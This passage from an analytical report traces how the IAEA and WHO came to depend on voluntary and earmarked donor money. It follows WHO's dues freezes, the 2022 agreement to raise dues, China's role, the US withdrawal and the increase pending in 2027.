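In July 2013 the Geneva Group and some Non-Aligned members clashed over the budget. The secretariat thought Western delegations had spent most of their time on the regular budget and neglected aid. The Board set up a working group, which held 15 plenary meetings over nine months. In its report, the group mostly invited members to pay more into the aid fund and to pay on time. One useful recommendation was to set the fund's targets in euros instead of dollars, which protected them from exchange-rate swings and made them easier to compare with the regular budget.

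### What voluntary money paid for

Governments have used voluntary money to pay for work they would not fund through higher dues, such as verifying the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. This was estimated to cost €9.2 million a year, including about €3 million for wider inspections under Iran's Additional Protocol. Findlay expected supporters of the agreement, including Japan and the EU, to cover the cost. He worried more about later years, when donors might lose interest in a compliant Iran and expect the agency to absorb the work into a budget with no real growth.

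The agency also could not use money to get experienced people at short notice. Its Iran team had around 50 staff and was allowed to choose the best inspectors and analysts from the rest of the agency. The IAEA recruits slowly, so other safeguards work was likely to lose capable staff before replacements arrived.

The Nuclear Security Fund pays for most of the agency's help in protecting nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. Donations to the fund grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but states' requests for help grew faster. The fund also competes with other programmes for donors' money. Canada, for example, has spent more than C$1 billion through the Global Partnership, which the G8 countries began in 2002, and a finance ministry that has already spent that much elsewhere may not want to give the IAEA more.

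The agency prepared its appeals for the Seibersdorf laboratories well, but the civilian laboratories were harder to fund than the one for analysing nuclear material. The agency had not renovated the laboratories since the 1960s, and they did not comply with its own safety and security recommendations. The secretariat prepared cost estimates and took diplomats, legislators and experts on tours of the buildings. US Senator Richard Lugar was appalled by what he saw and gave his support. A new laboratory for analysing nuclear material opened in 2013, on time and within budget. Renovating the laboratories for farming, medicine and other civilian uses required €20.6 million in voluntary contributions by the end of June 2015, but by July the agency had raised €8.3 million, or 40%.

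The agency now plans for much larger funding gaps. Members rejected the secretariat's proposal to let the 2026–2027 budget rise with inflation, which removed €51 million over the two years. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) lists €187.6 million of work for 2026 that the regular budget does not cover, about a quarter of the agency's planned resources. Of this, €28.2 million is for capital spending. These figures are what the secretariat hopes to raise, and it may receive considerably less.

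### The costs of relying on donors

The agency can offer only one-year contracts for posts that depend on voluntary money. Findlay reports that the agency has lost many leading experts who would not leave a job and a country for a post that might end after twelve months. Donors also provide nothing extra for managing their contributions, so regular staff must spend time raising, tracking and accounting for the money.

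Voluntary income has risen and fallen much more sharply than the regular budget, which makes long projects hard to plan. In his introduction to the 2014–2015 budget, Amano described such contributions as "unpredictable" and "often tied to restrictive conditions". A donor can pay for the activity it prefers even if the Board has prioritized something else.

Safeguards funding can also depend heavily on a few donors. In 2013 the United States provided about €57.9 million, roughly a third of the total, of which €22.2 million was voluntary. Carlson and Tilemann warn that extrabudgetary funding can weaken the agency's neutral character and give donors too much influence. They also note that some governments insisted on smaller budgets whatever the real costs, then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. This suits a large contributor, because it can get the work it wants without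 agreeing to a permanent budget increase or paying for other members' priorities.

Donor money has been somewhat separate from inspections. Shea wrote in 2006 that voluntary money for the safeguards department paid for equipment, or for inspections in states with nuclear weapons, and not for mandatory inspections. A state under inspection could reasonably object if a rival government paid the inspectors' salaries. But the separation also means donations do little to enlarge the core inspectorate, which depends on the regular budget. The Iran agreement came close to breaching this separation, because donors were to pay for monitoring that went beyond Iran's ordinary obligations.

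### A minor repair that stalled

By 2015, the 1999 amendment on two-year budgets had only just over half the ratifications it needed, although the external auditor had repeatedly urged members to ratify it. Among the reasons, Findlay mentions inertia and the amendment's unlucky association with a much more controversial one from the same session, which would enlarge the Board.

The amendment also needs more ratifications than it did a decade earlier, because the agency's membership has grown. With 180 members in 2025, the two-thirds threshold is 120.

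The staff still work around the Statute's annual budget rule. The IAEA prepared its latest budget for 2026 and 2027 together, but attached draft resolutions for 2026 alone. The secretariat can do this because planning two years ahead does not change what the Statute requires members to approve. It cannot increase the budget this way, because members have to approve any increase.

### Findlay's package deal and other ways to raise money

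Findlay proposed in 2016 that members settle these disputes together. The aid and nuclear security funds would move into the regular budget, along with other core work that donors were paying for. Shielding would end at once. To reassure donors, the Board would fix the ratio of safeguards to aid, perhaps at 60:40, for a set number of years. Developing countries would get predictable aid. Donors would see nuclear security recognized as a core task and wealthier developing countries pay their full share of safeguards costs.

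The fixed ratio would have ended much of the bargaining over aid, but it would also have tied aid strictly to safeguards, where the link had been loose. At 60:40, every extra euro for safeguards requires 67 cents for aid, which is near the top of the range between 2006 and 2012. For 2026 the agency expects €92.1 million in core funding for aid projects, and moving that into the regular budget would appear as an increase of about 21%. Donors could cut their voluntary payments by the same amount, but a finance ministry committed to a frozen budget might still refuse. If the larger budget then stayed frozen, aid would be more secure but could not grow.

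Findlay recognized that his reforms would be politically difficult. When the Board discussed an earlier set of reforms in 2008, several members insisted that all member states be included in any decision and that it be made by consensus. Members have not adopted Findlay's package. The IAEA still lists aid projects outside the regular budget, and shielding has declined on its old schedule.

Findlay's proposal for a nuclear emergency fund was more modest. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, about 200 people staffed the agency's emergency centre around the clock for 54 days, and the response used up all the uncommitted money in the 2012 safety and security budget. Findlay wanted rich members to put their savings from the end of shielding into a reserve, and the agency to keep unspent contributions instead of returning them. The shielding savings for 2015 and the €2.8 million in unused donations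 that the agency refunded in 2014 come to about €8.9 million, slightly less than one year's estimated costs for the Iran agreement. Most of that money would have come from the shielding savings, and the phase-out has since removed much of this source.

An endowment would invest donations and spend only the returns. Shea suggested one in 2006, with money from wealthy individuals, foundations, the nuclear industry and governments. If it paid out 4% a year, it would need €230 million to cover the Iran work alone and about €4 billion to cover the €159.4 million of unfunded operating work for 2026. By comparison, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US foundation, pledged $50 million in 2006 for a reserve of reactor fuel under the agency's control. The agency's latest budget does not list an endowment among its sources of money.

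User fees come closest to making income grow with the agency's work. John Carlson calculated for Findlay that a levy of 0.015 US cents per kilowatt-hour on the world's nuclear electricity would have raised $360 million in 2014, nearly as much as the agency's regular budget. Shea preferred a fixed percentage of a commodity price, so that income would rise with inflation without new negotiations. He estimated that 1% of nuclear generating costs would bring in $700 million a year from the United States alone.

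Findlay found nuclear electricity a poor measure of which states benefit from the agency or cost it money. Japan had shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and would have paid nothing, although its plants remained under safeguards. Italy has no nuclear power stations but imports nuclear electricity from France. Charging states for the safeguards they receive would favor nuclear-weapon states, which accept inspections only at selected facilities. China, with the fastest-growing reactor fleet, would have avoided the higher charges that South Korea and Japan paid. Fees for safety reviews could also discourage states from requesting reviews they need.

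A narrower version of the idea has survived. Shea wanted companies that export reactors to supply the inspection equipment and include its cost in the price of the reactor. In *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Findlay (2025) suggests a "newcomers fund" through which states planning new reactors would contribute in advance to safeguards in their own countries. The paper's summary lists the fund alongside more voluntary contributions and experts on loan from governments, so the agency would still depend heavily on donors.

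## How the WHO came to depend on earmarked money

The IAEA relies on donors for much of its work, but dues still cover more than half of its planned spending. At WHO, dues fell from about three quarters of income in the early 1970s to less than a sixth of the budget in 2020–2021. Donors gave the rest and decided in advance how WHO could spend most of it.

### What the Constitution allows

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) sets no limit on the budget. Under Articles 55 and 56, the Director-General prepares the estimates and the Executive Board submits them to the World Health Assembly with its recommendations. The Assembly, where each member state has one vote, then approves the budget and fixes the scale of assessments. Unlike the IAEA's Board, WHO's Board can advise against a budget but cannot stop it from reaching the full membership.

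The Constitution does not limit WHO's tasks much either. Article 2 lists 22 functions, and the last is "generally to take all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization". That objective is the highest possible level of health for everyone, so members have rarely had to worry that new work would require an amendment.

The World Health Assembly's own rules require a two-thirds majority to pass a budget. Article 60 of the Constitution requires two-thirds for "important questions" and lets the Assembly add further categories by simple majority. The article's examples do not include the budget, but the Assembly added "the amount of the effective working budget" in Rule 70 of WHO's *Rules of Procedure of the World Health Assembly*. The Assembly could presumably lower the threshold again without amending the Constitution. Rule 76 forbids secret ballots on budget questions, so a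 government that receives aid from a large contributor would have to vote against that contributor in public.

Members have amended the financial clauses of WHO's constitution once. The 1946 text required annual budget estimates, and an amendment that took effect in 1977 removed the word "annual" so that WHO could budget for two years at a time (WHO, *Constitution*, 1946). The IAEA's members have been trying to make much the same change since 1999. The rules on who approves WHO's budget and sets the scale of dues have not changed, so they cannot explain why dues lost their importance.

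Article 57 made the shift to donors possible. It lets the Assembly, or the Board on its behalf, accept gifts if their conditions are acceptable and consistent with WHO's objective and policies. It does not limit the size of gifts or require donors to leave any of the money unearmarked. The founders probably did not expect gifts to pay for most of the programme. In 2007, UN inspectors studied the constitutions of several agencies and concluded that dues were meant to fund most of the approved budgets, according to Global Health Watch's *Money Talks at the World Health Organization* (2017), a critical account by health campaigners.

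### The freezes of 1980 and 1993

In 1971, dues provided $75 million of WHO's $100 million budget. Other UN bodies, such as the UN Development Programme, gave about three quarters of the rest, and all other sources gave only about $6 million.

The Assembly voted in 1980 to hold dues to zero real growth, starting with the 1982–1983 budget, as the large contributors were urging throughout the UN system. In 1993 it went further and adopted zero nominal growth. *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023) traces WHO's growing reliance on voluntary contributions to these two decisions. By 2020–2021, dues made up only 16% of the approved budget, according to *Rationale for an increase in assessed contributions* (2022), which WHO's secretariat wrote for a working group of member states on the organization's finances.

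| Year or budget period | Change | Dues as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | None | 75% |
| 1980 | The Assembly votes for zero real growth | – |
| 1982–1983 | Zero real growth takes effect | – |
| 1986–1987 | None | 55% |
| 1988–1989 | Voluntary money overtakes dues | Below 50% |
| 1993 | The Assembly votes for zero nominal growth | – |
| 2010–2011 | None | 25% |
| 2020–2021 | None | 16% of the approved budget, 12% of the final one |

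*Figures from Global Health Watch, Iwunna and colleagues and WHO.*

Voluntary money overtook dues in 1988–1989 according to Global Health Watch, or by the early 1990s according to Iwunna and colleagues. The earlier date seems plausible, because in 1986–1987 dues of $543 million exceeded other contributions by only about $100 million. The two figures for 2020–2021 differ because donors gave about $2.2 billion more than the budget the Assembly had approved.

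Members applied the freezes slightly less strictly than the names suggest. For 1996–1997, the secretariat asked for a 16.2% increase over the previous budget and received 2.5%, according to The Pharma Letter, a trade publication. WHO's *Impact of zero real growth* (1999) records that the Board's committees were still asking in early 1999 what zero real growth would cost compared with zero nominal growth. By then the regular budget had lost about a fifth of its purchasing power, although its dollar total had risen.

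Gro Harlem Brundtland, who had become Director-General the previous year, told the Board that zero nominal growth was "all about minus" (WHO, *Director-General's introduction to the proposed budget 2000-2001*, 1999). But in the same speech she asked members only to avoid a decline, not to increase dues in real terms, and suggested that WHO could attract "a larger share of the voluntary cake". She had by then accepted that growth would have to come from donors.

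Late and missing payments made the shortage of dues worse. In 1985, the United States paid only 20% of what it owed to UN agencies. Many observers connected this with WHO's list of essential medicines, which American drug companies opposed. But the list can hardly explain all of this, because the United States also withheld money from agencies that had nothing to do with medicines. In January 1987, Director-General Halfdan Mahler called the proposed 1988–1989 budget a "phantom" because he expected a huge shortfall in contributions, according to *WHO Executive Board agrees on $633 million budget* (1987). In 1989, WHO collected just 70% of its dues.

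### Why WHO kept growing

The freezes applied to dues but not to gifts. With a rough adjustment for US consumer prices, the two kinds of income developed differently.

| Yearly average | Dues | Other income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 500 | 170 | 670 |
| 1986–1987 | 660 | 530 | 1,190 |
| 2020–2021 (approved budget) | 490 | 2,430 | 2,920 |

*Millions of US dollars in 2021 prices, calculated from the figures of Global Health Watch and Iwunna and colleagues.*

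The table suggests that dues bought about as much in 2021 as in 1971, while the total budget more than quadrupled. Dues had bought about a third more in the mid-1980s, but the two freezes erased that gain. US prices are an imperfect guide, though, because WHO pays much of its staff in Swiss francs and other currencies.

The main effect on the Assembly was a loss of control. It still approves the whole programme budget, including the part WHO expects donors to pay for, but its approval secures only the dues. Until Brundtland changed the practice, the secretariat listed only the voluntary money it knew about when it prepared the budget, which was always less than the amount that eventually arrived. She told the Board that this had led to "almost no discussion" of voluntary money in the governing bodies.

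An assembly that does not have to pay for its decisions can also make too many of them. Between 2017 and 2021, the Assembly and the Board adopted 396 resolutions and decisions, which the secretariat costed at $12.3 billion. Not all of this was additional spending, since much of the work would go into later budgets, but none of the money was assured. A government could vote for a new programme and leave donors to decide whether it would happen. Higher dues would have made members consider the cost when they voted.

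Some of the states that supported the freezes gave generously when they could choose the purpose. In 2015, the United States gave WHO $305 million in earmarked money, more than two and a half times its dues for 2017 ($115.4 million). The United Kingdom gave $157 million, nearly seven times its dues. These governments probably cared less about the size of WHO's total income than about who would decide how to spend it.

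### Did donors intend to limit WHO?

*The WHO's Shrinking Budget and Expanding Challenges* (2025) reports that speakers at a 2025 webinar described the freeze as an "artificial ceiling" imposed by a few rich states, and as a deliberate strategy to keep WHO "small and reliant on conditional funding". It is an AI-generated summary published by the Third World Network, a campaigning organization, so it is evidence that some critics hold this view, but little evidence that they are right.

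WHO came to rely on conditional funding, but it still grew. The large contributors wanted the same freeze at the IAEA and other UN bodies, so they were probably not targeting WHO specifically.

Supporters of tight budgets usually argue that they force an organization to economize, and WHO's experience provides some evidence for this. When Brundtland asked her senior managers to review all existing work in 1998, they identified more than 10% of regular-budget allocations, mostly in management, that WHO could move to higher priorities. That they found so much after years of real cuts suggests WHO still had waste to remove, though a director who wants to reorganize an institution has an incentive to find money to do so.

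The large contributors could not have maintained the freeze alone because they made up less than a third of the Assembly. Many other governments must have supported it or at least gone along with it. Poorer members also saved money when dues stayed flat, and Brundtland cited their tight budgets when explaining why she had not asked for more. When the UN General Assembly voted for higher UN dues in the early 2000s, WHO's Assembly kept its own freeze. A general policy of restraint that suited many governments explains these decisions better than a plan by a few donors. Still, governments that gained influence through earmarked contributions had little reason to restore dues.

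### Shortages inside a funded budget

Donors attach conditions to nearly all of their money. In 2022–2023, 87% of voluntary contributions were tightly earmarked for particular programmes and had to be spent within a set time, according to the WHO. Another 6% could be used within a broad theme, such as universal health coverage, and only 6.6% was fully flexible.

WHO divides its budget among health goals and then among headquarters, six regional offices and many country offices. Suppose two country offices each plan $10 million of work, and donors give $13 million to the first and $7 million to the second. WHO has raised the full $20 million, but the second office is still $3 million short. If the donors specified the country, WHO cannot transfer the first office's surplus and can fill the gap only with dues or other flexible money, which many other programmes also need.

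In 2020–2021, WHO had funding for 99% of its approved budget overall. But the secretariat found shortfalls in individual offices and activities totalling $615 million, without subtracting surpluses elsewhere, with about half of it in country offices. The programme to prepare countries for health emergencies had funding for 73% of its budget, with large differences between regions.

| Office | Share of preparedness budget received | Sum of local shortfalls (millions of dollars) |
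|---|---|---|
| Africa | 77% | 13.1 |
| Americas | 130% | 1.1 |
| South-East Asia | 42% | 4.3 |
| Europe | 71% | 4.3 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 61% | 7.6 |
| Western Pacific | 62% | 7.0 |
| Headquarters | 85% | 10.9 |
| All offices | 73% | 48.2 |

*Figures from WHO; the shortfalls do not add up exactly because of rounding.*

The Americas had more than their full budget but still had local shortfalls of $1.1 million. The programme for access to essential health services received 131% of its budget, the highest share of any programme, but it also had the largest local shortfalls, at $181 million. A programme can therefore look well funded in WHO's accounts while many of the offices that carry it out are short of money.

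The $615 million is probably an upper estimate. The secretariat measured shortfalls against the offices' own planned costs and assumed that no surplus could be moved. It was also arguing for higher dues. But Global Health Watch warns against describing any programme as overfunded, because the approved budgets are lower than the work requires.

WHO has little flexible money because it has so many fixed costs to cover. An expert committee estimated that dues would have to rise by 191% to pay for staff, travel, equipment and general running costs, so dues covered only about a third of these costs. As a result, technical staff spend time raising money for their own salaries. WHO signed 1,300 agreements for voluntary contributions in 2021, and each requires negotiation and reporting. Because much of the money is short-term, WHO has relied more on consultants and temporary staff, which it says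 makes it a less attractive employer.

Earmarked money can also create costs that outlast it. Over three decades, the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership that includes WHO, paid for staff and networks in poorer countries that also helped with other vaccines and detected outbreaks. As eradication came closer, the initiative began to withdraw from many of these countries. WHO estimated that maintaining the essential work in 2022–2023 would cost $322 million, but it began the period with no dedicated money for it. Donors' earlier choices thus led WHO to spend flexible funds on the most urgent needs, leaving other programmes without that money.

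### Why donors earmark

Donors earmark money partly to gain influence, but also because national rules require many aid agencies to specify how a recipient will use their money and to show that this use matches their own government's priorities. If such an agency cannot make an unrestricted gift, WHO must choose between an earmarked grant and no grant.

Donors also want measurable results. They can more easily show a parliament how many children received a vaccine than how much a new guideline improved health policy. In the third quarter of the 2016–2017 budget period, polio eradication accounted for 35.2% of all earmarked contributions, while work on the social causes of ill health received 0.2%. The ten best-funded of the 33 programmes received 84%. Each donor's priorities are understandable, but no donor is responsible for how the money is divided overall.

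In the 1990s, governments had another reason to be careful with unrestricted money. Sir John Bourn, head of the UK's National Audit Office, resigned as WHO's external auditor and complained that its leadership had not cooperated with him. WHO's Africa office also faced allegations of fraud. Earmarking gives a donor a specific project to check and a simple way to stop paying, although it does not prevent fraud.

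Critics worry about this control, particularly when a single donor dominates a field. In a 2007 memorandum, Arata Kochi, head of WHO's malaria programme, complained that the Gates Foundation's dominance of malaria research could stifle differing views and weaken WHO's role in making policy. In 2013, the foundation gave WHO more than any government did. Kochi's complaint was mainly about research funding, and it does not show that the foundation changed any particular WHO recommendation. But officials whose programmes depend on a donor take a risk by criticizing it, so the small number of such complaints is weak evidence for or against donor influence.

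### Emergency preparedness before Ebola and COVID-19

WHO was short of money before the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014. Devex, a news site on international aid, reported from the 2013 Assembly that WHO was "suffering from deep budget cuts" just as it faced a new coronavirus and a new strain of bird flu. Many people believe that WHO's finances weakened its response to Ebola. Global Health Watch argues that donors' influence had eroded WHO's expertise and staff, and that the Ebola crisis had made this clear, but it gives little evidence for the connection. The Devex report does not show how much of the cuts fell on outbreak work, or whether more flexible funding would have protected it.

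The figures for 2016–2017, between the two crises, are more useful. Ebola had by then shown the danger, but 15.8% of earmarked contributions went to outbreak and crisis response and only 2.1% to preparedness in individual countries. Donors were far more willing to pay for current emergencies than to prepare for future ones. These figures exclude dues and other flexible money, some of which WHO was using to support its new emergencies programme. Overall funding was therefore less skewed against preparedness than donors' choices alone would suggest.

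The 73% figure covers 2020–2021, after the pandemic had begun, so it does not show how well WHO had prepared countries for COVID-19 by the end of 2019. The secretariat said that emergency programmes were among the least funded in those years. This is true of preparedness, which ranked third from the bottom of twelve programmes, but the detection and response programme received 87% of its budget and ranked near the middle.

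The pandemic provides good evidence that more money does not necessarily close the gaps. Most of the roughly $2.2 billion that WHO received beyond its approved budget went to emergency appeals and polio eradication. None went to its base programmes, which include preparedness and most of its permanent work.

It is much less certain how much difference better-funded preparedness would have made. Governments run their own hospitals, laboratories and border controls, and a worldwide shortfall of $48 million is tiny compared with what they spend. The shortfall might still have mattered in countries where WHO helps run disease surveillance, because early warning can be very valuable. Nobody has measured this effect. The expert panels that reviewed WHO's response to COVID-19 nevertheless called for dues to make up a larger share of its funding, and in 2022 members agreed to raise them.

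## The WHO's attempt to raise its dues again, 2021–2026

The freeze on dues was a World Health Assembly policy, so members could end it by an ordinary decision without amending WHO's constitution. It still took them sixteen months of talks to agree, in May 2022, that dues should more than double, and each step of the rise requires another vote. They have approved two increases of 20%, in 2023 and 2025. But the United States left in January 2026, which cost WHO more in dues than the second increase had added.

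### The talks of 2021–2022

In January 2021, a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO's Executive Board set up a Working Group on Sustainable Financing, with representatives of all member states. Its chair, Björn Kümmel of Germany's health ministry, said people had told him the job was "un-doable" (Cullinan and Heilprin 2022, *WHO Financing Reform Overwhelmingly Backed*). The group considered raising dues to 50% of the base budget by 2028–2029. The base budget pays for WHO's permanent programmes but not for emergency appeals or polio eradication. One of the panels that had reviewed WHO's pandemic response wanted 66%.

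Most governments favoured an increase. Fletcher (2022), in *WHO Member States Fail to Agree on Raising Assessed Contributions*, reported that about 90 of the 100 countries that answered the group in writing supported one, as did the whole African bloc. Diplomatic observers named the United States, Russia, Brazil, Japan, Monaco and Poland as the main holdouts, with China undecided. These few countries were enough to prevent a consensus, and in January 2022 the group reported that it had not reached one, "given the limited time".

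President Biden's administration was sympathetic to WHO, but higher dues would have needed approval from Congress, where Republicans were increasingly hostile. Voluntary contributions were easier because the government could spread them across several agencies' budgets. Other governments reportedly worried that the rest of the UN system would demand higher dues too. This fear probably mattered more than the cost of WHO's own increase, which would be only about $600 million a year for all members combined.

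The group met twice more. At the first meeting, according to WHO, members discussed what might keep their governments from accepting higher dues, such as the need for a parliament's approval or an approaching election. At the second, in late April 2022, they agreed on a new text that kept the goal of 50% but gave members until 2030–2031 to reach it. The Assembly adopted the recommendations in full the following month.

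The pandemic clearly helped. The working group listed it first among its reasons for calling the old system unsustainable, and the UN Foundation's *The 75th World Health Assembly in review* credits it with making governments face the gap between what they expected of WHO and what they paid. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 did not have this effect. But WHO had already identified its dependence on a few donors as a major problem in 2017, and the talks failed in January 2022, during the pandemic. The pandemic also strained national budgets, which gave reluctant governments an argument for paying less. It probably put the question on the agenda and made a flat refusal embarrassing, but members agreed only when they had more time and a say over each increase.

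### What members agreed to

WHO's *Sustainable financing* (2022) presents dues covering 50% of the core budget as an "aspiration" and includes a request that the secretariat propose increases through the normal budget cycle. Governments that supported the decision in 2022 therefore did not commit themselves to any later increase, although officials usually describe the agreement as a promise to reach 50%.

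The 50% target is also a fixed sum of $2,182 million, however large later budgets become. The group set it at half the approved base budget for 2022–2023, about $4,364 million, to give members certainty about the cost. Members ended the freeze on dues but did not link them to inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, $2,182 million in 2030–2031 will buy what about $1,720 million bought in 2022–2023, or 39% of that period's base budget.

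| Budget period | Dues in the working group's example | Dues in the secretariat's later plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 957 | 957 |
| 2024–2025 | 1,148 (+20%) | 1,148 (+20%) |
| 2026–2027 | 1,550 (+35%) | 1,378 (+20%) |
| 2028–2029 | 2,182 (+40%) | 1,722 (+25%) |
| 2030–2031 | – | 2,182 (+27%) |

*Millions of US dollars; figures from WHO.*

In return for higher dues, the secretariat had to carry out reforms. Cullinan and Heilprin write that the United States was particularly insistent on this. The secretariat promised an implementation plan and regular progress reports, and members set up a task group on the WHO's budgeting and governance. Members also wanted to see the cost of new initiatives before approving them, which addressed their habit of passing resolutions without funding them. They assess progress on reform whenever they consider another increase, which gives the secretariat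 a strong incentive to deliver. But there is no exact point at which an organization becomes transparent or efficient enough, so a government that doesn't want to pay more can always ask for more reform first.

Dues were to cover only half of the base budget. For the rest, WHO held an Investment Round, a series of events at which governments and other donors pledged money for 2025–2028, preferably with few conditions. By February 2025 it had raised $1.7 billion, less than half its target, and about three quarters of that came from European countries (Anderson 2025, *WHO Faces China Pushback on Member State Fee Increase*). Brazil and Saudi Arabia had co-hosted fundraising events but pledged nothing. The round attracted more than 40 first-time donors, many of them poorer countries, but their gifts were too small to end WHO's dependence on a few governments.

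### China and the second increase

Members approved the first increase in 2023 as part of the 2024–2025 budget, whose base segment was $4.97 billion. The second met more resistance when the Executive Board discussed it in February 2025. China asked for several options for the increase, including one as low as 5%. Its delegate said China did not know how much it would have to pay and could not agree "under such opacity". Chile and Peru supported the long-term goal but worried about the cost in a weak economy.

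China's complaint about missing information had some basis, because WHO's country-by-country calculations are dated 8 February, four days after the complaint. Under these calculations, China's yearly dues would rise 57%, from $87.6 million to $137.8 million. More than half of the rise came from the new UN scale of assessments, which raised China's share from 15.3% to 20.0% to reflect its economic growth. The 20% increase in dues accounted for the other $23 million. With a 5% increase, China would have paid about $17 million a year less. Brazil's dues would fall from $11.6 million to $9.7 million even with the full 20% increase, because its share of the scale had dropped by almost a third.

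Some other members had also asked for alternatives, but the secretariat presented only the 20% option. WHO argued in its draft budget that members had already agreed on a deadline, so a smaller increase would require larger and less achievable ones later. The later increases would indeed have been larger. After a 20% increase, dues had to rise by about 26% in each of the next two budgets to reach $2,182 million by 2030–2031. They would have had to rise by about 35% each time after a 5% increase, and by about 38% after no increase.

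Later that month, only one other state joined China in opposing the increase (Health Policy Watch, *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*). Nobody objected when the Assembly approved it on 20 May. *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* (Anderson, 2025) reports that by then members were less worried about the price than about WHO's survival. But delegates from the Americas wanted a fairer distribution among regions, and others asked WHO not to accept new tasks without funding (Chakamba, 2025, *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*).

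On the same day, China announced that it would give WHO $500 million over five years. Anderson notes that it was unclear whether this included the increase in China's dues. If it did, the increase, at about $50 million a year, would make up about half of the pledge.

### The American withdrawal

When the United States joined WHO in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year. It gave notice in January 2025 and left on 22 January 2026. By May it had still not paid its arrears, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*.

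WHO kept the remaining members' bills as they were and planned without the American share of dues, 22%, rather than dividing it among them. It calls this the "78% model". Dues for 2026–2027 therefore nominally total $1,378 million, but the remaining members owe only about $1,075 million of that. The second increase raised their dues by about $179 million over two years, less than the $253 million the American share had been worth in the previous budget.

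China became the largest payer of dues. Its 20% share of the full scale is almost 26% of what the remaining members owe, more than the 22% the United States used to pay.

WHO lost even more in voluntary contributions. It had expected about $900 million from the United States in 2024–2025, most of it voluntary. The United States had provided about a third of WHO's emergency funding, half of its tuberculosis funding and three quarters of its funding for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases. Slow payment of dues made WHO's position worse by forcing it to rely more on tightly earmarked contributions, as WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) explains.

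The secretariat reduced its draft base budget for 2026–2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.9 billion and then to about $4.2 billion, which the Assembly approved together with the higher dues. WHO describes this as a 22% cut, but that is relative to the first draft, which had included an increase. The cut from the previous budget is 14%, according to Devex's *What you need to know about WHO's 2026-2027 budget proposal*. Headquarters lost nearly a quarter of its funding. WHO halved the number of assistant directors-general, cut the number of directors by almost half, and dismissed many lower-ranking staff. The job cuts helped reduce the expected shortfall for 2026–2027 from $1.79 billion to $1.05 billion, so much of the early improvement in WHO's finances came from spending cuts.

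Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, says the cuts would have been "much worse" without the two increases. He has an obvious interest in saying so while he campaigns for a third, but the figures partly support him. Without the increases, the remaining members would owe about $746 million for 2026–2027, which is $328 million less than they do. The extra $328 million is nearly 8% of the base budget, and WHO can spend it on whatever it needs most.

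### Why the share of dues can rise without more money

The share of an organization's budget covered by dues can rise because dues increase or because the rest of the budget shrinks. If an organization receives 50 million in dues and 150 million in gifts, dues cover 25% of its budget. If donors then withdraw 50 million, the share rises to 33%, although no member pays more.

Part of the recent change at the WHO is of this kind. The table includes only the remaining members' dues, so the American departure does not distort the comparison.

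| | Dues (millions) | Base budget (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | 896 | 4,970 | 18% |
| 2026–2027, with no increase in dues | 896 | 4,270 | 21% |
| 2026–2027, with no cut to the budget | 1,075 | 4,970 | 22% |
| 2026–2027, as approved | 1,075 | 4,270 | 25% |

*Calculated from the figures of WHO and Devex, in US dollars.*

The share of the budget covered by dues rose by about seven percentage points. The smaller budget alone would have raised it by three points, and the higher dues alone by nearly four. Anderson reports that dues will cover 40% of the base budget in 2026–2027, but by WHO's figures they will cover only about 32%, even counting the unpaid American dues.

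Members cannot reach the 2022 target of $2,182 million by shrinking the budget, but the figure still includes dues from the United States. If members approve every increase and the United States stays out, WHO can expect about $1,700 million, or 39% of the 2022–2023 base budget before inflation. To reach the full target without the United States, the remaining members would have to double what they pay now, which they have not agreed to do.

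### The increase due in 2027

At the Assembly of May 2026, Tedros asked members to approve three more increases, in 2027, 2029 and 2031, according to Infobae's *Tedros pide a los Estados miembros cumplir con los aumentos pendientes* (2026). The Assembly votes on each two-year budget in the year before it starts, so an increase approved in 2031 would take effect in 2032–2033, one budget later than the 2030–2031 deadline set in 2022. Tedros had warned of this delay in February 2025 and said that refusing the second increase would postpone the target further, to 2034–2035.

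The extra step could make each increase easier to accept. The secretariat's earlier plan included a 25% increase for 2028–2029. Reaching the same target in three equal steps would require increases of about 17% each. China's dues would rise by about $34 million a year with a 25% increase and about $23 million a year with a 17% increase.

WHO normally takes a preliminary draft budget to its regional committees about 18 months before the budget begins, so governments were due to start discussing the 2028–2029 budget in 2026. In a speech to the Executive Board that May, Tedros called the Board's meeting in January and February 2027 "crucial" for the next increase (WHO, 2026). He was still appealing for the increase at a regional meeting in Cairo in October (Anews, *Eastern Mediterranean hardest hit by attacks on healthcare, funding cuts*, 2026). The increase is on course for a vote in May 2027,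 but approval is far from certain.

WHO's improved finances could weaken its case for higher dues. The organization had secured 85% of its base budget for 2026–2027 by February 2026 and 95% by October. Tedros told the Cairo meeting that since he took office in 2017, WHO's reserves had doubled and its budget had grown by 23%. That is a little over 2% a year, so the budget has probably shrunk after inflation. But a finance ministry that hears of stable finances and doubled reserves may wonder why WHO needs more. A less visible problem is that much of the voluntary money is still earmarked. Tedros said in February that emergency preparedness was among the areas left short, according to Anews' *WHO chief calls 2025 a year of stark contrasts* (2026).

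The same Assembly will choose Tedros's successor. CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO* reports that one of the seven candidates, Indonesia's health minister Budi Gunadi Sadikin, wants dues to cover more than half of the budget, though he would first look for savings within WHO. China also has a candidate, and it will take part in the Executive Board's discussion of the increase, having joined the Board in May 2026. All 47 African members supported the 2025 increase, and China may hesitate to oppose this one while it is asking for their votes.

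## The United Nations budget

Like WHO's members, the UN General Assembly can increase its organization's budget by an ordinary decision. For forty years it adopted budgets by the two-thirds vote the Charter requires. Since 1986 it has mostly sought consensus, although the two-thirds rule is unchanged.

### Budgets by majority vote

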